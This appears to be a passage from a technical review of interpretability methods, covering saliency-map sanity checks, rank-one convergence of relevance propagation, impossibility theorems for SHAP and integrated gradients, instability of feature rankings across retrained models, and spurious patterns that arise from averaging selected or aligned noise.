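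Later work has revised some of these findings. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports different Guided BackProp maps from those in the 2018 paper and confirms that the earlier code had a bug. The bug kept the Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomised. The X-ray comparison may have the same fault if it came from the same code. But Sixt and colleagues also found that the maps stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised, and that several other methods failed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified do respond to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that much of the bird's outline disappears when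 the weights are randomised.

### How a backward pass can redraw the image

Guided BackProp can reproduce an image because it discards negative gradients. In a simple example, a layer of eight units receives two pixels. Each unit has a weight vector of length 1, and the vectors point in evenly spaced directions, at 22.5°, 67.5° and so on. The image is x = (1, 0), which points at 0°. ReLU outputs zero for the four units whose vectors point away from the image, so only the units at ±22.5° and ±67.5° stay active. The class score adds the units at 22.5° and −67.5° and subtracts the other two.

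The gradient adds and subtracts the vectors in the same way, giving (0, −1.08), which is at right angles to the image. Guided BackProp drops the two subtracted units and adds the others, giving (1.31, −0.54), which is 22.5° from the image. Reversing the sign of every output weight makes whatever raised the score lower it. The gradient also reverses, to (0, 1.08), but Guided BackProp gives (1.31, 0.54), which is again 22.5° from the image. With many units pointing in random directions, the parts at right angles to the image largely cancel, and the Guided BackProp map approaches a copy of the image. In 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel proved a result of this kind for Guided BackProp with weights drawn from a normal distribution.

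### How relevance rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in layer-wise relevance propagation. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If the neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, they receive 9 and −3. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, so the first input receives 6 and the second receives nothing. This makes the maps much less noisy, but it also means that each step down a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix, so the pattern in the map hardly depends on the weights of the later layers.

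Suppose each layer has two neurons and passes relevance down by multiplying it by the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The map for "cat" starts from relevance (1, 0) at the top, and the map for "dog" starts from (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
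| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 10 | (0.5714, 0.4286) | (0.5714, 0.4286) |

The difference between the classes shrinks to three tenths of its size at every layer, and after ten layers it is invisible. Sixt and colleagues proved that the same happens when the matrices differ from layer to layer. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are non-negative matrices that approach a limit, their product converges to a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ, in which every column is a multiple of the single vector c. The theorem excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. For any starting relevance v,

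Cv = c(γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number, so v can change the size or sign of the result but not its direction. Programs rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the size too.

The columns of the matrix are like a fan of arrows, all in the same quarter of the page. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a positive mixture of the old ones, so the new arrows lie between the old ones and the fan narrows. The plain gradient does not converge in this way because its matrices have negative entries, which can put new arrows outside the fan.

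The last layers of a network do the most to separate classes, so a converged map contains almost no information about which class was chosen. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, using 200 images. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results. It was at least 0.99 for almost every method that modifies the backward pass, and for the z⁺ rule it exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

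DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that did not converge. It passes down differences from a reference input, and its positive and negative scores can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The methods that failed include PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues had designed to separate signal from distractors, so a method can solve one problem with attribution maps and still have another. However, the evidence that PatternAttribution converges is mainly empirical and comes from a single set of learned patterns.

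Many practitioners now use the basic rule in the final layers and a version of the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly helps. In the network VGG-16, the final layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, but they could not change which details stood out within an area. They suggest that the problem had gone unnoticed because most test photographs contain a single kind of object and nobody knows what the correct map should look like. They also accept that it may not matter for some purposes, such as predicting Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, where local, low-level features are enough and there is no competing object.

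### The alignment account

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both families of methods. Guided BackProp and the z⁺ rule both delete negative terms during the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues proved that, in a network with one large hidden layer of random weights, any such rule yields a map that points in approximately the same direction as the image, provided the weights favour no direction. In deeper networks, they argue, the effect builds up, because a backward signal that resembles one layer's activity produces a signal that resembles the activity of the layer below even more closely. Randomising the upper layers does not interrupt this process, so the map barely changes.

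Their experiments on VGG-16 support the account. The more layers used a deleting rule, the more closely the map matched the image, especially when the weights were random. The account also predicts that the distribution of the random weights matters. Weights drawn from a normal distribution or from a ring, which favour no direction, produced similar copies of the image. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, produced much worse copies.

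Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They count this against the rank-one argument, which they read as predicting that no change to the upper layers should matter. The result limits that argument more than it refutes it, because the theorem excludes some sparse matrices and Sixt and colleagues themselves expected slower convergence in convolutional layers.

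Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show the input information used in a decision instead of scoring the inputs. Training does affect the maps, since those from the random network reproduced the whole picture, while those from the trained one lost the leaves and branches and kept the edges of the bird. But Zheng and colleagues did not demonstrate that the information is used, because information can reach the upper layers of a network without affecting the score for a particular class.

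### Objections to the tests

The tests have problems of their own. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the weight test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network ought to rely on the digit, and a random network will respond to it as well, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps may therefore be alike even if the method is perfect. In causal terms, the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use, so they should compare maps over a range of tasks:

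Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 tests covered only tasks for which the difference in the square brackets may be small for reasons other than a fault in the attribution method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they truncated some of the digits, half of the set, by deleting the bottom half of each image, and trained a network to tell whole digits from truncated ones. The trained and random networks now gave clearly different Guided BackProp maps for the same whole digit. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The gradient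 and Guided BackProp both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for an untrained one.

These examples refute the claim that Guided BackProp maps never depend on training, but they do not rebut Sixt and colleagues, who compared two classes within one network. The espresso network had no class for baboons, so it could have filtered out the baboon from the early layers onwards, and a method unaffected by the last layers could still produce the right map.

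Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. They noticed that Guided BackProp and several versions of relevance propagation did badly when the weights were random but beat the gradient when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output. One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. For patches A and B from two maps, SSIM contains the factor

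(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their success in 2018 may have come from that.

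Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should sometimes change little when weights are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the pixel should score near zero both before and after randomisation. In their example, smooth areas such as a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant when they randomised VGG-16 above layer 12. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

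Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one set of activations is at least K times as large as another, the probability that the weaker set contributes more to a neuron with random weights is at most the chance that a Cauchy variable exceeds K. For two sets with the same number of activations and K = 10, this upper bound is about 3 per cent. Zheng and colleagues dispute how much this explains. They kept only the weakest tenth of the active units at a given layer, and the maps hardly changed when that layer was near the output.

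*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, compared attribution maps before and after randomising the network's weights, starting with the classifier. SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier was randomised and 0.81 after the next block was too, compared with 0.39 and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The study concludes that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 once the middle blocks were randomised, so the map did depend on learned weights lower in the network.

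The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests maps built into a network for medical images. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that the maps had barely changed. But the overlap between their top 10 per cent regions was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

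Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One revision averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient-based methods then did worse, while Guided BackProp and the z⁺ rule barely moved. The other revision drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity:

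(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. The reasoning is that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. This revision ranks Guided BackProp above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 conclusion. No method ranked best on every network, and in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores.

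Hedström and colleagues assessed the reliability of all three tests by making slight or severe changes to the inputs and the weights and checking whether the test results responded appropriately. In all 16 comparisons, one of the revised tests was more reliable than the original, often by a small margin, but none scored above 0.74 out of 1. The entropy test also can't detect changes in position, because a histogram ignores where values occur. A map whose highlights moved from the dog to the cat would score zero, the same as an unchanged map.

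### What a pass or a failure shows

A failure is most informative when the whole network is randomised, the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and trained and random networks should differ on the task. A map that stays the same under those conditions cannot support any claim about what the network learned. A failure after randomising only the upper layers is weaker evidence, because the lower layers are still trained. Neither result shows that the highlighted pixels are unimportant to the network, since the network may rely on the same contours that the map copies from the image.

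Passing the check shows little more than that the map depends on the weights. The gradient of the classifier f = X₁ − 1.01X₂ passes because it changes whenever the weights change, but it still gives a large score to the suppressor X₂. The map of the white cross would also pass, but it does not show whether the network recognises crosses or adds up brightness. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, and not to rank the methods that pass. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tried changed to some degree, so all of them pass by that standard.

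### A random network as the null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some points in the salmon's brain appeared to have a statistically significant response to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It recommends running the entire analysis on networks with random weights and using the results as the null hypothesis, meaning what one would expect if there were nothing to find.

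The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over the words of each sentence. For each layer, they correlated the main components of that averaged activity with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were nominally significant, with p-values below 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity, also predicted the sentiment better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

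The researchers left out the correction for multiple tests on purpose, to imitate the salmon study, and they do not expect the individual correlations to survive it. They regard this as the easy case. An effect can also be far above chance and yet no larger than a random network would produce, and no correction for multiple tests would reveal that. For such cases they propose a formal test. Choose a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, compute it for the trained network, and repeat the analysis on B random networks. The p-value is

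p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

When the researchers applied this test to 1,000 review sentences and 100 random versions of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The comparison isolates what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in each word's representation before the first layer and survives a pass through random layers.

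These experiments all concern probes, but the same procedure could apply to attribution maps and their averages. Suppose a researcher reports that 60 per cent of the total score in a mean map falls inside the lesions. If random networks of the same design typically give 55 per cent, most of the effect comes from the images and the method. Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies here. If the lesions are the only conspicuous thing in the scans, random networks may match a trained network that does rely on them, so a match would not show whether the trained network uses the lesions.

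*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating random networks as a low bar. Researchers need to say whether they randomised every weight, a single block or only the labels, because each null answers a different question. The paper's framework is not meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, or for studies of how well people understand an explanation. A small p-value also does not identify the correct explanation when several incompatible ones fit equally well. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and predicts that it will be common in networks with redundant pathways.

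## How networks that behave differently can receive the same attribution

Two trained networks can respond to a feature in opposite ways and still get the same attribution map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. If a map changes when researchers randomise the weights, it must depend on those weights, but that doesn't establish how the network responds to a feature.

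Two practical tasks concern how a network's output changes for inputs near the present one. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a higher chance of a loan. In spurious-feature detection, someone checks whether the output responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### Completeness and linearity

Let Φⱼ(f, μ, x) be the score that a method gives to feature j of the input x, where μ is the distribution of reference inputs. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, with the average output over μ in place of the output at a single reference input:

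Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

Linearity concerns models in which the features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A method is linear if it gives feature j of such a model the same score as it would give if fⱼ were the whole model. For these models, the two properties together leave the method no freedom:

Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. The gradient and occlusion are not complete. The formula includes the output at the feature's current value and the average output over the reference values, but not how the output changes near the current value.

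For example, suppose the input has a single feature, x = 0, and the reference inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Average output | Attribution | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) = −x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = 1 from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Three of these models have an attribution of zero, although one rises at x = 0, one falls and one is flat. The fourth has a positive attribution, but small changes to x do not change its output. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1 as this model does, but steep ramps centred on −0.5 and 0.5 would give the same attribution.

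### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way near x, for example that its output rises with feature j. The alternative is some other behaviour, for example that the output falls. The user sees only the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h, which may depend on the scores in any way. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures:

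Spec = lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f, μ, x)) among models that satisfy the null hypothesis

Sens = lowest value of h(Φ(f, μ, x)) among models that satisfy the alternative

The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule h,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

No rule for reading the map can guarantee a better combination of specificity and sensitivity than ignoring the map and rejecting the null hypothesis at random. A user who rejects at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ.

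The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some reference inputs have values outside the neighbourhood in question. A black reference image meets this condition for any pixel that is not itself nearly black.
- The class of models is rich enough to include models with either behaviour near x that continue in straight lines further away. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

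The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but have the same scores. In the one-feature example, the neighbourhood runs from −0.2 to 0.2. One model rises there, with f(x) = x, and the other falls, with f(x) = −x. Each model's output stays constant to the left of −0.2 and continues to the right of 0.2 as a straight line with slope β. For the rising model, the left part contributes −0.08 to the average output, the middle contributes nothing, and the right part contributes 0.08 + 0.16β. The average is therefore 0.16β, and since the output at x = 0 is 0, the attribution is −0.16β. For the falling model, the −0.08 and 0.08 swap places, so the attribution is again −0.16β. A slope of −3.125 gives both models a score of 0.5, and other slopes can give them any other score.

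If there are more features, the two models can be chosen so that their outputs don't depend on them. Those features then score zero, and the whole maps agree. The rule h therefore rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. Specificity can be no higher than 1 − p and sensitivity no higher than p, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The argument extends to groups of features and covers the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but did not prove one.

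Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to assess eligibility rules for cancer trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. To see how this kind of inference can fail, suppose an outcome measure is 1 when exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise. Adding the first rule raises the measure by 1 if the second is absent and lowers it by 1 if the second is present. The first rule's Shapley value is the mean of 1 and −1, which is zero, although adding or dropping the rule always changes the outcome.

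### Experiments with trained networks

The theorem does not establish whether training on real data produces networks whose maps are misleading in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks, with different random seeds and similar accuracy, on each of eight standard datasets. Five contained tables of data on subjects such as wine origin and credit approval, and three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing or everyday objects.

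For each network, the researchers took 20 test examples and measured the network's behaviour directly. They made 20 copies of each example, varying a single feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature increased than when it decreased, and whether the sign and size of the attribution predicted this. For spurious features, they counted a network as sensitive if its output varied more across the copies than in 80 per cent of comparable cases, and tried to predict this from the size of the attribution. They repeated each test with 40 thresholds and plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.

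On the tabular data, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference input of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but it was often near chance with either. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tasks and no better on many others.

On the images, all the methods, including the gradient, performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, so the slope at one point is a better guide to what happens nearby. The image tests support narrower conclusions than the tabular ones because each feature was a single pixel, the researchers sampled only ten pixels per test, and they had to estimate SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. People seldom use a heatmap to predict the effect of making one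 pixel slightly brighter, and these results do not establish how well the maps identify larger regions.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem covers the worst case. Two awkward models are enough to reduce the guarantee to chance, and training may never produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that ordinary significance tests also have to work for every model under consideration. They also proved an average-case result for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose n = 2, x = 1 and the reference inputs are −0.9 and 0.9 in equal numbers. If a is 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average reference output is 0.81, so the attribution is −0.81, but the slope is 1. Across all values of a, the attribution has the wrong sign about 31 per cent of the time. This is much better than guessing, but these models are far simpler than a neural network.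 The experiments are stronger evidence about trained networks than either proof.

The reply about worst cases has some force, because what a user can learn from a map depends on what they already know about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for tabular data, defining an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, since the model could do anything a short distance away. If the user also knows limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slope changes, the gradient becomes informative. For example, if the slope is 1 and cannot change by more than 2 per unit, the output must keep rising for at least half a unit. Similarly, SHAP values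 are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. This standard is weak, because an explanation can meet it by ruling out only a few behaviours, and the user has to learn the limits from somewhere other than the map.

Collecting more maps helps in simple cases. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discarding features with small averages. In the one-feature example, averaging would distinguish f(x) = x, whose absolute score averages 0.5 over the reference range, from the constant model, which scores zero everywhere. But Günther and colleagues proved that for the unrestricted classes, any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is as uninformative as one.

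Another reply is that the gradient was designed to measure the effect of small changes and does so well. Bilodeau and colleagues agree, and proved that for a small enough change, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a model that responds to the feature from one that barely responds. Complete and linear methods cannot do better than guessing even then, because their scores depend on the model's behaviour at distant reference inputs. However, how small the change must be depends on how fast the network's slope varies, which the gradient does not measure. In the researchers' experiments, a change of 10 per cent was already too large for the gradient to be reliable.

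Defenders of SHAP and integrated gradients can also say that these methods are meant to answer a different question. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference input as an answer to "Compared to what?", and argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. On this view, the score of 0.5 in the table is accurate, because the output at x = 0 is 0.5 higher than the average over the reference inputs. This seems right, and the theorem does not contradict it. But the theorem does rule out using that score, without further knowledge of the model, to decide whether someone should raise the feature or whether the network ignores it.

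### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on a precise question and then running the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within a distance δ of its present value, pick n values at random in that range and see whether the output moves. Count the present output as zero, and suppose that the output either stays at zero or rises by at least ε somewhere in the range. If it cannot change faster than L per unit, a rise of ε at one point keeps it above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. A random query lands in this window with probability 2ε/(Lδ), provided that the window fits inside the range. The test never raises a false alarm, and

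Sens = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the response, and five queries have a 92 per cent chance. The impossibility proof still applies to complete and linear methods under the same limit on steepness, because the models in the proof can satisfy that limit.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may have to change together, because each additional feature shrinks the chance of success by the same factor. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of about 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. For 20 pixels, the formula gives about 200 million. They also proved that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case. The approach therefore suits questions about a few named features, but a search through every pixel of a photograph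 would need some further guide to which pixels to change. Removal curves, which track the output while someone deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, use the map as that guide.

### Equally accurate networks that rely on different features

Many people want a ranking of features that would still hold if someone retrained the network. A single ranking can describe the retrained networks only if they all rely on the features in the same order.

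In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) give an example of networks with similar accuracy whose attributions rank features differently. They generated 1,000 points with four features and a target that depended on x₁ and x₂ in exactly the same way, somewhat on x₃ and not at all on x₄. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0.75. They trained five networks, whose typical errors on test data were between 0.47 and 0.62, while the target's standard deviation was 4.91. They then computed SHAP values for an input where all four features had the same value. The SHAP values ranked x₂ above x₁ for four of the networks and x₁ above x₂ for the fifth, which was the second most accurate.

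Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can avoid this problem. They write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and define three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: it places one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

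The main assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for the model that relies more on k, so it is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer. They also summarise the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both.

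The conclusion follows almost immediately from the Rashomon property, so the important question is when that property holds. Its definition includes no condition on accuracy, but the conflict matters most when the models are equally accurate, because otherwise one could discard the worse model. Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate models with opposite rankings exist if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the class of models allows the swap. For instance, if 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ is a good model of such data, 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ is equally good.

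Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to make two features swap places in an importance ranking when a model is retrained. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2 per cent. These models were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

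Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the same data. Among 20 retrained networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features (87 per cent) changed places in more than a tenth of comparisons, against 37 per cent for the trees. Errors in estimating SHAP values explain little of this. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network and repeated only the estimation, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, and a larger sample of reference inputs reduced that to 4 per cent. Some of the instability may come from the way they split the data into training and test sets differently for each model. When they fixed the split for the boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

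### What averaging over retrained models gives up

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models independently and average their importance scores. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a version of this procedure raised the stability of the rankings on the breast cancer data from 0.339 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement. The averaged ranking is no longer complete, meaning that it doesn't order every pair of features, because interchangeable features should end up tied.

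Averaged attributions tie exactly only when each feature dominates equally often, which seldom happens in small collections of models. When Laberge and colleagues averaged the SHAP values of their five networks, x₂ scored 4.65 and x₁ scored 3.90, which looks like a real difference even though the two features play identical roles. They recommend keeping only the statements that hold for all sufficiently accurate models. In their example, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃ and x₄, but neither ranks above the other. Caraker and colleagues instead test whether the average difference between two features is large compared with its variation across models. For the two measures of tumour size, averages over 25 models still gave conflicting orders 30 per cent of the time, and by their formula it would take about 120 models to get below 5 per cent.

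The average also does not describe the particular network that someone is using. Suppose that network A relies only on x₁, with importance scores of (1, 0), and network B relies only on x₂, with scores of (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong about both. If a hospital uses network A, the average credits x₂ with half the importance although A ignores it. Averaging does describe a real model in one case. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the mean of the signed values is exactly the attribution for a combined model that averages the networks' outputs. This does not hold for Caraker and colleagues' scores, because they take absolute values before averaging.

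Caraker and colleagues accept that averaging discards information about the individual model, and note that this information would change with retraining. It is therefore an unreliable guide to the data, but an engineer needs it to find a fault in a particular network. For that purpose, they recommend reporting the network's own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning that their order may be unstable.

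## How averaging can produce a pattern the network does not use

An average over retrained networks can be wrong about every one of them. An average over inputs can even show a pattern that none of the inputs contains, because the rule used to choose or align the inputs adds its own structure to the average. This is easiest to see when the inputs are pure noise.

### Selecting noise that resembles a template

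In a 28 × 28 noise image x, every pixel is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any picture can serve as a template t, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The correlation of x with the template is z = Σ tᵢxᵢ, which has the same distribution as each pixel. About 2.3 per cent of these images have z above 2, and we average only those.

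Each image is the sum of a part along the template, zt, and a remainder that is independent of z. Selecting on z therefore leaves the mean of the remainder at zero, but it removes all the low values of z. The mean of the selected images converges to

E[z | z > 2] × t = φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) × t ≈ 2.37t

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability. No selected image looks like the template, since the part along the template typically makes up less than 1 per cent of the image's squared pixel values. But the mean looks more like it as the number of images grows:

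| Noise images generated | Images kept | Typical cosine similarity of the mean to the template |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 44,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 440,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

The template could be a face, a digit or a tumour. If the researcher kept images at random instead, the mean would shrink towards zero.

Structural biologists face this problem in cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs molecules from large numbers of very noisy pictures. A program first searches the pictures for patches that resemble a template of the expected molecule. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory studied what happens when the pictures contain no molecules in *Structure from Noise* (2025). Suppose the program keeps every patch whose correlation with at least one of several templates exceeds a threshold T, then sorts the patches into as many classes as there are templates. The class averages, divided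 by T, converge to the templates as first the amount of noise and then the threshold increase. With the single template above, the average divided by T is 1.19 times the template at T = 2 and 1.06 times the template at T = 4. In one experiment, the researchers searched a three-dimensional volume of pure noise for the enzyme beta-galactosidase, and the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

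The selector can also be a neural network, such as Topaz, which biologists use to find molecules in electron microscope images. When Balanov and colleagues ran Topaz on pure noise, the mean of the patches it picked had a faint circular spot in the middle, while the mean of randomly chosen patches was essentially zero. They also split the noise into two independent halves and built a three-dimensional reconstruction from each. The two reconstructions agreed closely when Topaz or template matching had picked the patches, but not when the patches were chosen at random. Biologists use agreement between halves as a standard quality check, but it fails here because the same selector processed both halves. Similarly, a mean attribution map may reappear in a second batch of scans only because the researchers processed both batches in the same way.

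A similar problem arises when researchers summarise what a unit in a network detects from only its highest-scoring inputs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this for networks that process DNA sequences. The paper calls the resulting maps descriptive and does not claim to control their error rate.

### Einstein from noise

Alignment can create a false pattern even if nobody discards any images. If you shift each noise image, wrapping it around at the edges, to the position where it best matches a portrait of Einstein, and then average the shifted images, the result resembles the portrait. Researchers call this effect "Einstein from noise".

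The smallest case has two pixels and the template (1, −1). Alignment swaps the pixels if that improves the match, so the larger value always comes first. Each pixel averages zero before alignment, but the mean of the aligned images converges to (0.56, −0.56), a scaled copy of the template.

An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, and the phase determines where the crests fall. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) proved that the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error proportional to 1/M for M noise images. The strengths need not match, but the face is still recognisable because edges and contours depend mainly on the phases. For very large images, the strengths also match up to a common factor if the template meets certain conditions. With some kinds of noise the phases do not converge, but the average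 always correlates positively with the template.

Biologists had to worry about this after a team published the structure of an HIV molecule in 2013. Critics asked whether the team's images contained any molecules or only noise.

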